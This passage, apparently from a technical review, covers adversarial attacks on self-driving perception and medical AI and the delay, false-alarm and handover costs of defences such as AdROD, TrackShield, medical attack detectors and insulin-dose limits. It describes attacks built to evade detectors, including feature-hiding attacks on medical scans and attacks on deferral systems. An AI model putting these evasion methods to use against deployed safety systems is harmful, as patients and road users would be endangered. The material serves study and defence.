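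That number is so low because every new track is young and has few matches, which meets two of the three criteria for deletion. During a sustained alarm, TrackShield therefore deletes every new track, including those of real pedestrians and cars. In a separate accuracy test, the undefended tracker under attack missed 8,263 of 12,075 real object positions and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, it reported only 36 false positions but missed 12,047 real ones. The planner receives an almost empty list on time, which is dangerous if it treats the road as clear. The planner also needs the alarm so that it can switch to a fallback.

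In one of seven test videos, the attack had little effect without a defence, raising the average number of tracks from 41.5 to 50.2 and slowing the pipeline by 6%. With TrackShield running, the number of tracks fell to 4. The attack may have hidden some of the real objects, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that TrackShield may have removed too much. If so, an attacker too weak to overload the tracker could still cause the defence to remove tracks of real objects.

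The cap also covers only the matching rounds. When Gu and colleagues added similar controls to a tracker that also compares objects' appearance, tracking time under attack fell from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame. Comparing appearance, which happens before the cap applies, took about 10.85 of those 10.94 seconds. None of the attacks was adaptive. An adaptive attacker could not exceed the cap but could target the stages it doesn't cover.

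## How much delay and interruption can a car tolerate?

A car can usually tolerate a delay of about a tenth of a second per frame and wrong answers on a few frames, because its camera captures the same sign many times as it approaches a junction. False alarms are a bigger problem. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of frames would raise an alarm about once a second, and stopping the car in response could block traffic, as robotaxis did when they stopped in the road in 2025 and 2026. The AdROD defence can save computation by running its most demanding step only after a sign suddenly disappears from view, but in simulations at 40 km/h this step sometimes came too late.

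### From milliseconds to metres

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds between frames. A system that handles one frame at a time must finish within that interval or skip some frames. Published deadlines are looser. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 milliseconds for a car's perception, taken from a 2018 study of computers for self-driving cars. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) cites the same limit from SAE J2735, a standard for messages between vehicles and roadside equipment.

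A system can process frames as fast as the camera captures them and still deliver each answer late, as happens when diffusion purification runs on parallel processors. The table shows how far a car travels during various delays.

| Delay | Example | Distance at 40 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 ms | One frame at 30 frames a second | 0.4 m | 0.9 m |
| 100 ms | The published deadline | 1.1 m | 2.8 m |
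| 150 ms | Waiting three frames at 20 frames a second | 1.7 m | 4.2 m |
| 200 ms | One estimate for diffusion purification | 2.2 m | 5.6 m |
| 600 ms | Waiting three frames at 5 frames a second | 6.7 m | 16.7 m |

Braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 96 metres from 100 km/h. A defence that delays braking by 200 milliseconds adds about 6% to the stopping distance at 100 km/h. This is harmless if the car still has enough room to stop. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h that recognised a stop sign 60 metres before the junction could wait 2.6 seconds before braking. But if a pedestrian steps out 16 metres ahead of a car at 40 km/h, the car must start braking at that rate within about 50 milliseconds, so the same defence would be too slow.

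Some defences are too slow for a moving car. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker, a certified defence that runs an object detection model on many masked copies of each image, takes 96.6 times as long as the model alone. On the small vehicle computer they used, that would be about 1.4 seconds per frame, enough for a car at 40 km/h to travel about 16 metres.

### How often would the alarm go off?

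Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, tried feature squeezing on three models that steer a car directly from a camera image. These models output a steering angle instead of a class, so the detector compares the angles for the original image and a squeezed copy, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold.

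With a threshold of 0.05 on a steering scale of −1 to 1, the detector caught 78% of attacked frames and flagged 5% of clean ones. With a threshold of 0.01, it caught almost every attack but flagged 40% of clean frames. Adversarial training did much worse, with the three strongest attacks still succeeding at least 89% of the time against the retrained models.

The figure of 78% probably overstates the detector's performance. Deng and colleagues assumed that malware inside the car alters each image before the model receives it. They did not test an attack designed to get past feature squeezing, because a known attack of this kind took 20 to 30 seconds per image, too slow for a moving car. But an attacker can compute a pattern in advance and apply it to every frame, as two of their five attacks did.

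At 20 frames a second, a false positive rate of 5% means one false alarm a second. A designer could require three alarms in a row before the car reacts. If frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would have a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which is still about nine an hour. That is far too many if each one makes the car brake hard.

Frames are not independent, because whatever triggers the detector in one frame, such as a shadow across the road, is usually still there in the next. Suppose a false alarm in one frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next, while the overall rate stays at 5%. A run of false alarms then starts about every five seconds, and 64% of the runs last at least three frames, so the car would react to a false alarm about every eight seconds.

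The rule also delays real alarms. If the detector caught each attacked frame with an independent probability of 78%, it would need about five frames on average to raise three alarms in a row. That takes a quarter of a second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 2.8 metres. But if the detector misses an attack in one frame, it is likely to miss it in the next, so in some cases it would never raise three alarms in a row.

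A car could respond to weak evidence of an attack by running a slower, more reliable check instead of braking, and continue driving if the check finds nothing. One version of AdROD works this way.

### Ten new models for every frame

AdROD protects the object detection model that finds signs, people and vehicles in a camera image. It is meant to stop patches that hide an object, give it the wrong label or shift its box. For each frame it makes up to ten altered copies of the model, so an attacker cannot know in advance which copies a patch will have to fool. Each copy involves three steps:

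1. The system draws random numbers, and a second network, called a HyperNetwork, turns them into small changes to the model's weights.
2. The same random numbers set an order for shuffling the pixels within each block of 4 by 4. Training has taught the HyperNetwork to produce copies that can read images shuffled in this way, but the shuffling breaks up the patch's pattern.
3. The altered copy looks for objects in the shuffled image.

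The changes to a layer take the form

Θ′ = Θ + BA

where Θ is the layer's original table of weights, and B and A are two much thinner tables. For a layer with 512 by 512 weights, the HyperNetwork would have to produce 262,144 numbers to replace Θ. With B and A only four columns and four rows wide, it produces 4,096. This shrank the HyperNetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

The two kinds of variation work much better together than either does alone. On photographs of stop signs with a digital patch, the attack succeeded on 70.5% of images when the copies did not vary, 61.3% when only the weights varied, 49.8% when only the shuffling varied, and 19.5% when both varied.

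Each of the ten copies also makes its own mistakes, so a system that kept every object reported by any copy would report many false ones. Wu and colleagues found that the copies disagree more about a real object that a patch is hiding than about a false one. The always-on version of AdROD therefore keeps all confident detections, adds the ten others on which the copies disagree most, and merges the result with the output of the original model. On ordinary images, this version scored 0.541 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.562 for the original model.

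This version is slow. It processed 5.4 frames a second on the vehicle computer (a Jetson AGX Xavier), or one about every 185 milliseconds.

### Waiting for a sign to vanish

The second version runs only the original model until an object disappears suspiciously. A tracker predicts where each object should appear in the next frame. Objects normally leave the picture gradually, as they shrink into the distance or pass behind something, so if one vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system starts making altered copies of the model. It runs the copies one at a time and stops once they have found every missing object near its predicted position.

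| Version | Frames per second | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no defence | 66.9 | 15 ms |
| Always-on | 5.4 | 185 ms |
| Triggered, no attack | 68.7 | 15 ms |
| Triggered, average under attack | 13.9 | 72 ms |

The average of 72 milliseconds meets the 100-millisecond deadline, but it comes from frames in which about three copies were enough. The defence is slowest when the attack hides the sign from every copy, because the system then runs all ten. That takes nearly 200 milliseconds, about 13 times as long as the original model.

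If the copies keep failing, the system issues a warning and switches them off to save computation. The planner then has a warning but no reading of the sign, just as it would with a detection-only defence, and needs one of the fallbacks described earlier.

Waiting three frames before running the copies is a compromise between stopping attacks and avoiding unnecessary runs. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a printed patch succeeded in 3.3% of frames when the copies ran after one missing frame, 5.8% after three and 7.9% after five. But the original model often loses a real object for a moment without any attack, and with a one-frame wait the copies ran almost every time that happened.

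### AdROD on real roads

In an outdoor test, Wu and colleagues attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Without a defence, the patch had no effect until the car was 12 metres away. It then succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in every frame between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames after that. Averaged over the approach, it succeeded in 2.5% of frames against the always-on defence and 5.8% against the triggered one.

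The results were weaker in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party. A car drove at 20 km/h and recorded 10 frames a second with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller. Without a defence, two patches succeeded in 75.9% and 71.9% of frames. The always-on version cut these rates to 31.0% and 21.9%, and the triggered version cut both to about 34%. These percentages would match samples of 29 and 32 frames, so the differences between the two versions could easily be chance, but the improvement over no defence is too large to be chance.

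AdROD's main advantage over adversarial training is that it needs no examples of attacks. A model trained on patched stop signs did about as well as AdROD on stop signs, with attacks succeeding on 9% to 19% of images. On patched images of people, attacks succeeded about two-thirds of the time against that model and 9% to 17% of the time against AdROD. Neither helped much against semi-transparent patterns that covered the whole sign and were more than about 30% opaque.

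Wu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on the always-on version. The attacker knew everything except the random numbers, and looked for a patch that fooled both the original model and a set of altered copies. The best such patch succeeded on 25.7% of images, up from 19.5% for an attacker who ignored the defence. A second attack also tried to make the copies' outputs match, so that the hidden sign would not be among the objects on which they differed most, but it was less effective than the first.

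These attacks may have been weaker than they could have been. The patch fooled the original model on about 62% of images when the search used two copies, but on only about 22% when it used ten. Averaging over more copies ought to help an attacker who searches well enough, so the drop suggests the search failed. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector failed in a similar way before they found a better one.

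### When the trigger comes too late

Wu and colleagues simulated a car driving towards a stop sign with a patch on it to test whether the car would stop. The car began to brake once it had detected the sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. A run counted as a missed stop if the car never confirmed the sign in this way and drove on. Without an attack, the car stopped before the line at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, with or without AdROD.

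Under attack, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. AdROD's always-on version missed none up to 40 km/h, and its triggered version missed none up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h. Between 20 and 35 km/h, the triggered version stopped slightly further from the line because it followed the sign steadily once it started, whereas the always-on version sometimes had to wait for its copies to disagree. At 40 km/h, the always-on version stopped further from the line.

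These runs used 20 perception updates a second. A busy computer may complete fewer, for example when an attacker floods the tracker with phantom objects. When Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to as little as 5 updates a second, both versions still stopped almost every time at 20 to 30 km/h. At 40 km/h, the always-on version missed no stops at any update rate, but the triggered version missed more stops at 5 to 10 updates a second.

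The distances from the outdoor test help explain this. The patch worked best between 12 and 4 metres from the sign, and a car at 40 km/h crosses those 8 metres in 0.72 seconds. A camera running at 20 frames a second captures 14 frames in that time, so waiting for three leaves 11. At 5 frames a second it captures only three or four, so the same wait leaves at most one. The tracker also needs to have detected the sign before the patch took effect, which is less likely when the camera captures only a few frames of it.

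The always-on version performs better in the simulation even at 5 updates a second, which is about the rate it reached on the Jetson. But a slow computer also delays each result. At 185 milliseconds per frame, a car travelling at 40 km/h would move another 2.1 metres before it detected the sign. A faster computer could avoid most of this delay, but it would have to run ten extra models on every frame of every journey, even though nearly all journeys involve no attack.

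Wu and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the triggered version. If a patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, the tracker never follows it, so its absence doesn't set off the trigger and the copies never run. An attacker who knew the trigger would aim for this. Stickers that change a sign's label but leave its box in place might not set off the trigger either. AdROD also isn't designed to stop attacks that create objects, such as a projected phantom sign.

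Wu and colleagues suggest running the copies at regular intervals as a backup. On the Jetson, one full check a second would take almost a fifth of the computer's time. A sign could then go unnoticed for up to a second, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres, so the checks would have to be more frequent at higher speeds.

### Do a few wrong frames matter?

Missed detections often don't matter, because the sign may still be too far away or a tracker can bridge a short gap. Most of the commercial cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested remember signs they have already detected, which has a similar effect and may partly explain why attacks on them rarely worked.

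A rule like the one in Wu and colleagues' simulation can turn a mediocre defence into a fairly good one. Suppose the car gets ten frames of a sign and must detect it in at least three. In the third-party results for one of the patches, the undefended model detects the sign in 28% of frames and the defended (triggered) version in 66%. If frames were independent, the undefended car would miss the sign about 44% of the time, and the defended car about 0.4% of the time. The defence would therefore reduce missed signs by a factor of about 100, even though it only halves the share of wrong frames.

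This calculation overstates how well the defence works, for the same reason as the calculation about false alarms. A patch tends to work at particular distances, so the failures cluster. In the outdoor test without a defence, the patch succeeded in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. A car that had not yet confirmed the sign could not have done so over that stretch.

A car that remembers every sign it detects will also remember false ones, so an attacker may need to fool it only briefly to give it a false speed limit.

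For these reasons, the success rate of an attack on single images is a poor predictor of what a car will do. *SoK* reviewed 53 papers up to 2021 on attacks and defences for driving systems and found a general lack of tests on whole systems. It also introduced a simulation platform and used it to test attacks on stop sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. Results for the model alone often contradicted those for the whole car.

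A 2017 paper argued that there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples in object detection for self-driving cars, but two papers in 2018 demonstrated physical attacks on object detectors. Later work, including AdROD and the study of commercial cars, has partly filled the gap that *SoK* identified. But AdROD's test of a complete driving system simulated a single manoeuvre. Its real-world tests measured detection in recorded frames, and the defence did not control a car.

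### Handing over to the driver

If a defence cannot recover the sign, the car may have to hand control to a person. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for this handover in automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h. It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so a stop sign at a junction would normally fall outside it.

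The car issues a "transition demand" to ask the driver to take over, for reasons such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The system must suspend anything else the driver is doing on the car's built-in displays. If the driver doesn't take over during the transition, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which it also uses after a severe failure. It may stop in places such as the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane.

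The system performs an emergency manoeuvre if the car would have to brake at 5 metres per second squared or more to avoid a collision. At that point, a driver would rarely have time to respond.

The regulation requires the active system to "manage all situations including failures", and the demand that the driver take over must not itself endanger anyone. Both requirements apply while the system waits for the driver. If the driver takes five seconds to respond at 130 km/h, the car travels 180 metres in that time. A detector that only withheld an answer would leave the car without part of its perception over that distance, so the car would need other sensors, earlier readings or a robust model.

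A defence must also avoid raising too many false alarms. If a car issued a transition demand for each one, automating the drive would have little point even at the optimistic rate of nine an hour.

### What stopping has cost robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it stops or requests remote help. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, many robotaxis did so at once. These incidents involved a power cut, flat batteries and floods, and none was an attack.

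On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next day (SpaceDaily).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why its cars stopped for so long. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But in uncertain cases, a car may also request confirmation before it proceeds. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars.

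A queue like this can grow quickly. In an invented example, 20 operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. If 20 requests a minute arrive, most cars get an answer almost at once. If 100 a minute arrive for ten minutes, 600 requests are still waiting at the end, and the last car in the queue waits another 15 minutes. An attacker who put patches at many junctions might cause a backlog like this, and so might a detector that raises false alarms in heavy rain.

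Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In terms of Chow's rule, it reduced refusals because they had turned out to be disruptive. The benefit depends on the cars being right about the junctions they now cross without asking.

Stopped cars caused trouble again in 2026. Over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco traffic ran out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*) and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A stopped car is harder to move once its battery is empty. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

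A stopped car can harm people who are nowhere near it. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses. It also notes Waymo's data showing that the company's cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. News reports pick out the worst cases, so they show that the harm from a stop varies enormously, but not how often a stop causes harm.

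That variation changes the threshold at which a car should refuse to answer. In the earlier example, a loss of 50 from an emergency stop gave a threshold of 5%. If stopping would block an ambulance and the loss were 200, the threshold would rise to 20%. On an empty street, where the loss might be 5, it would fall to 0.5%. A car with a fixed threshold will therefore stop too often in some places and too rarely in others.

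## How much delay and interruption can medical uses tolerate?

Most medical uses can tolerate far more delay than driving. A mammogram can wait days for another reading, and even an emergency stroke scan leaves time for some defences that would be much too slow in a car. Bedside monitors and automated insulin pumps can tolerate less delay, because the patient's condition keeps changing while the system gives no answer. For most diagnosis, a hospital can therefore flag suspicious scans for a person to read, provided it has enough readers and a working detector. Detectors for medical images have looked almost perfect against ordinary attacks, but most failed against an attack designed to evade them.

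### From two weeks to ten seconds

Medical deadlines range from about two weeks to ten seconds, and most diagnosis is at the slow end. Yet papers on adversarial examples often mention medical diagnosis alongside driving as a use that needs answers in real time.

In England, women usually get breast screening results within two weeks. Laboratories report most biopsies within days, but a pathologist usually examines a frozen section, a tissue sample taken during an operation, within about 20 minutes while the surgeon waits.

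Strokes are more urgent. Jeffrey Saver estimated in 2006 that a typical patient with a large untreated stroke loses 1.9 million brain cells a minute. The American Heart Association's 2018 guideline aimed for a brain scan within 20 minutes of arrival and clot-dissolving treatment within 60 minutes, for at least half of the patients who might benefit. The international standard for heart monitors allows even less time, 10 seconds between the heart stopping and the alarm.

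An automated insulin system measures glucose and adjusts the dose day and night. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024), in *GlucOS*, describe one that recalculates the dose every five minutes. They note that too much insulin can kill a person within hours and too little within days.

| Use | Time allowed | Who can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | About two weeks | Another radiologist |
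| Ordinary biopsy | Days | Another pathologist |
| Frozen section | About 20 minutes | The pathologist on duty |
| Stroke scan | 60 minutes from arrival to treatment | The radiologist or stroke specialist on call |
| Heart monitoring | 10 seconds to the alarm | A nurse, once an alarm sounds |
| Automated insulin delivery | A new decision every five minutes | The patient or a carer, if awake |

These limits make some slow defences practical. DiffPure took 13.3 seconds to clean one ImageNet picture. That delay rules it out for driving but would hardly matter for a single X-ray. It could still be too slow for a stroke scan with hundreds of slices, because at that speed one processor would need more than an hour to clean 300 slices one by one.

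The effect of returning ⊥ (no answer) also varies. Stroke software often just moves urgent scans up a specialist's queue, so the specialist still reads a scan that gets ⊥, but perhaps later. Saver estimates that a stroke patient loses 19 million brain cells during a ten-minute wait, so a hospital should move stroke scans that get ⊥ to the front of the queue.

Staff take a silent heart monitor to mean that the patient is well, so the monitor has to sound an alarm when the detector outputs ⊥. But nurses already hear too many alarms, and 72% to 99% of clinical alarms are false, according to a 2013 review by Sendelbach and Funk. A detector that added more false alarms could make nurses slower to respond to a real cardiac arrest.

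### Are attacks on medical scans easy to detect?

Digital tests are more realistic for medicine than for driving, because someone who gains access to a hospital's image files can set every pixel directly.

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The models classified 88% to 94% of clean images correctly. Three of the four attacks cut this accuracy to below 1% by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. Attacks on ordinary photographs often need a limit above 8/255 to produce the attacker's chosen label reliably.

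The same attacks were easy to detect. A detector based on the density score described earlier had an AUC above 99% for every attack and all three kinds of image, and one trained on the model's internal features had an AUC above 98%. The lowest AUC was 65%, for a detector that measures how an image's features are spaced relative to those of its neighbours. The test sets ranged from 2,129 retinal photographs to only 107 skin photographs, before the researchers removed those the model had misclassified.

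Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, explain why such attacks stand out. In a model with two classes, the gradient that guides the attack through feature i is

(1 − p₁) · (w_i0 − w_i1)

where p₁ is the model's probability for the label the attacker wants, and w_i0 and w_i1 are the fixed weights that connect the feature to the two classes. As the attack proceeds, p₁ changes but the weights don't. Every step therefore pushes the features in the same direction, and they end up far from those of any normal scan.

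Because these features are easy to move, an attacker can also move them back. Yao and colleagues modelled the normal features of the target class in every layer of the network and added a term to the attack that kept the altered scan's features close to them. They tested this on public collections of 3,663 retinal photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays. The table shows the results for one attack on the X-rays, with changes of at most 1/256. The last two columns give the share of attacks each detector caught when set to flag 10% of clean scans.

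| What the detector uses | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, hidden attack | Caught, ordinary attack | Caught, hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density score | 100% | 73.1% | 100% | 6.8% |
| Distance from the class average | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Spacing of neighbouring features | 100% | 48.6% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Support vector machine on the features | 100% | 16.7% | 100% | 6.9% |
| Neural network on the features | 100% | 31.8% | 100% | 0.7% |

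All five detectors flagged attacked scans less often than clean ones. An AUC of 0% means every attacked scan looked more normal to the detector than every clean scan. A defender could also flag scans that look too normal, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an average score instead.

The attack also worked when the attacker knew the diagnostic model's design but not its trained weights. On retinal photographs with a budget of 4/256, the second detector's AUC fell from 100% to 9.1%. However, hiding the attacks reduced the share that fooled the diagnostic model from 83.2% to 68.2%. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) extends this kind of attack to three-dimensional scans.

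### Detectors built to resist hidden attacks

Three of the same researchers then designed a defence against their own attack. In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) found that an attacker can alter features near the model's output far more than those near its input. In one test, an attack raised the average feature value by 481% in the second-last layer but by only 7% after the first block of layers.

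Their defence compresses each scan as a JPEG, then uses a separate detector for each diagnosis to examine features from several depths of the model. They trained these detectors against attacks designed to account for the compression and evade detection. The full system had an AUC of 98.7% to 100% against three kinds of adaptive attack with changes of up to 16/256.

How well a detector works depends on the attack budget used to train it. In a test on retinal photographs, a detector trained on changes of up to 2/256 had an AUC of 95.6% against attacks of that size and 0% against attacks of up to 16/256. One trained on 16/256 had an AUC of 100% against large attacks but only 85.0% against those limited to 2/256. The weakness against small attacks matters because tiny changes are enough to fool medical models. A hospital could use detectors trained at several budgets, but it would then have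 to handle the false alarms from all of them.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a simpler detector, which works like feature squeezing but adds a little random noise to the scan instead of removing detail. It repeats this eight times per image and takes the median result. Across three models and three collections of X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, it caught 94.8% of successful attacks on average, with 3.0% false positives.

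They write of "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" but did not try one. An obvious attack would average over many noisy copies to find a change that survives the noise, as attackers did against the dropout detector and DiffPure. Without such a test, the 94.8% figure applies only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

Some of the evidence also leaves out difficult cases. In a separate test that included failed attacks, the detector flagged 86.1% of all 624 attacked chest X-rays, but 98.0% of the 429 on which the model had originally been most confident in the correct diagnosis. A hospital could send low-confidence scans to a radiologist, but it would have to identify them without knowing the correct diagnosis or seeing the unaltered scan.

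### What does sending a scan to a clinician cost?

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans a day and its attack detector has a false positive rate of 2%. Even with no attacks, it flags 20 scans a day for an extra human reading. If each reading takes five minutes, the extra readings take an hour and 40 minutes a day. With the noise-based detector's 3.0% rate, they would take two and a half hours.

Nearly all of these alarms would be false. If an attacker altered one scan in 10,000 and the detector caught 95% of attacks, it would catch one attack every ten or eleven days and raise about 210 false alarms in that time. A radiologist who had found nothing wrong with the last 200 flagged scans might check the next one less carefully.

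Reviewing flagged scans also takes clinicians' time from other work. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that fast-paced clinics already overload clinicians, who are often reluctant to spend time on AI systems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a real-world study of an assistant that warns clinicians of possible errors. Clinicians who received many alerts had longer visits but also a greater reduction in treatment errors. Interruptions can therefore be worthwhile when the alerts are useful, but few alarms from an attack detector would be.

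Screening can handle a large number of alarms more easily than emergency care can. Suppose an attacker makes the detector flag 600 of one day's 1,000 scans. Reading them at five minutes each would take 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six radiologists. A screening service could spread this over ten working days, at five hours a day, and still send most results within two weeks. A stroke unit could not wait that long, and the screening service could not keep up if the attack continued every day.

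### Learning when to defer

Hospitals can also defer scans to clinicians when an AI model is uncertain for reasons other than an attack. CoDoC, a research system from Google, learns when to accept a model's reading and when to defer to a clinician. The model gives each scan a score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). CoDoC compares past scores with clinicians' readings and the confirmed diagnoses to find the scores at which clinicians are more accurate. It typically accepts the model's reading when the score is very low or very high and defers to a clinician when the score is in between.

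*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of UK mammograms without missing any additional cancers. In simulations, it cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two-thirds. With tuberculosis X-rays, it helped with three of five commercial AI systems. All these tests used historical data.

CoDoC was not designed to stop attacks, and it uses only the AI's score, not the scan. If an attacker makes the AI confident that a cancer is absent, CoDoC will probably accept the answer, and no clinician will see the scan. An attacker could also create work for clinicians by pushing scores into the middle range. To catch these attacks, a separate detector would have to check the scan before CoDoC uses the AI's score.

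Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked systems that choose whether an AI model or one of several experts should handle a case. These systems score each option based on the input and send the case to the highest scorer. The attacker alters the input to change the scores, either to keep the case from the best expert or to send it to a particular one. Montreuil and colleagues suggest that a specialist paid per case might have a financial reason to attract more cases.

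The experiment used CIFAR-100 and simulated experts who were usually right about their own categories. The table shows how often the system as a whole gave the right answer.

| Test | Ordinary deferral system | System trained to resist the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that avoids the best expert | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends cases to the weakest expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

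The defence lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when there is no attack. It was not tested on medical scans, and human specialists would differ from the simulated experts. For example, a radiologist might notice that a case belongs with someone else and send it on, though that would take more time.

Deferral also assumes that a qualified person is available. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* notes that two readers for every mammogram is standard in Europe and that staff shortages have increased interest in replacing one of them with AI. In a large NHS study, Google's AI software detected more cancers than human readers and produced fewer false positives. But a third expert had to settle disagreements more often when one reader was an AI than when both were human, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting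 breast cancer* (2026). If hospitals employ fewer readers because AI does part of the work, they will have fewer people to handle a sudden increase in flagged scans.

### When withholding an answer changes the treatment

If an insulin pump's controller refuses to answer and outputs ⊥, the pump can stop, repeat the last dose or deliver a standard background dose. Each of these is a treatment, so the pump has no neutral way to refuse. Stopping is often the safest choice for a short time, because nobody can remove insulin once it is delivered, but a long stop is dangerous.

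GlucOS lets a neural network control the insulin dose but limits how far it can depart from a simpler controller. The network predicts meals and delivers insulin early, while the simpler controller reacts only to measured glucose and the insulin already delivered. GlucOS compares the two controllers' doses over the past three hours and lets the network exceed the simpler controller's total by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, which is 2.4 units for someone who needs 0.8 units an hour. If a dose would exceed the limit, GlucOS reduces it to fit and continues operating. This design resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the backup limits the main controller instead of replacing it.

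Venugopalan and colleagues tested this limit on 21 simulated patients, using a malicious network whose output was ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the patients' time in the healthy glucose range fell from 88.4% to zero, and the overdose would probably have killed them. With the limit, they spent 78.2% of the time in range, above the recommended minimum of 70%. When the network was not malicious, the limit reduced simulated adults' time in range only slightly, from 93.5% to 92.9%.

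GlucOS also checks whether the patient's body is responding as expected. If glucose falls at least 30 milligrams per decilitre per hour faster than predicted, GlucOS stops the insulin. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, it alerts the patient and switches to manual dosing. A separate alert warns of low glucose about 15 minutes ahead, so the patient can eat sugar. In the first version, this alert depended on an internet connection, and one participant stopped receiving it on a canoeing trip. The team then moved the alert into the core of the app.

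Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) argue in *KnowSafe* against relying on a shutdown, which interrupts regular treatment, or on a person, who may have too little time to respond. Their system predicts glucose levels and calculates corrective doses before the patient reaches a dangerous level, like the recovery methods for vehicles described earlier. In simulations of attacks and faults in the controller, it prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for a method based only on rules and 52.7% for one based only on learning from data. About one hazard in 14 still occurred, so a patient would need another safeguard.

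Both systems depend on trustworthy glucose readings. A false reading could mislead the simple controller in GlucOS as well as the neural network. Glucose is also harder to extrapolate from earlier readings than a car's speed, because an unannounced meal or exercise can change it quickly. *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2024) examines how a learned insulin controller performs when sensors fail completely and when their readings are subtly wrong.

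Fixed dosing limits can reduce the harm from a wrong dose, whatever caused it. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) applies such limits in a separate layer after a language model proposes a dose, and doesn't treat the model's explanation as evidence that the dose is safe.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on medical device cybersecurity in 2025. The agency asks manufacturers to protect a device's critical functions even when an attacker has compromised part of it, and to design for network outages and denial-of-service attacks. It also asks them to specify how well each part can work if it loses contact with the rest of the system. An insulin pump that stopped whenever it detected an attack would fit poorly with this advice, unless the manufacturer could show that stopping was safe and that the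 patient could take over.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists adversarial examples, which it calls "model evasion", and poisoned training data among the threats to consider. It sets no minimum detection rate or minimum accuracy under attack. Such guidance is not binding, but US law requires manufacturers of connected medical devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses.

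### Has anyone attacked a medical model?

No one appears to have publicly documented an adversarial example being used against a medical model in service. KnowSafe cites more than 14 vulnerability reports and 92 FDA recalls for automated insulin systems over about a decade, but these concern software faults and security weaknesses, not adversarial examples.

In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues showed that an attacker could intercept CT scans. They did this with a hospital's permission by connecting a small device to its network. They also built software that added or removed signs of lung cancer, and the altered scans fooled both radiologists and AI. Asking a clinician to read such a scan doesn't help, so the hospital would need to take a new one, as Miller and colleagues recommend.

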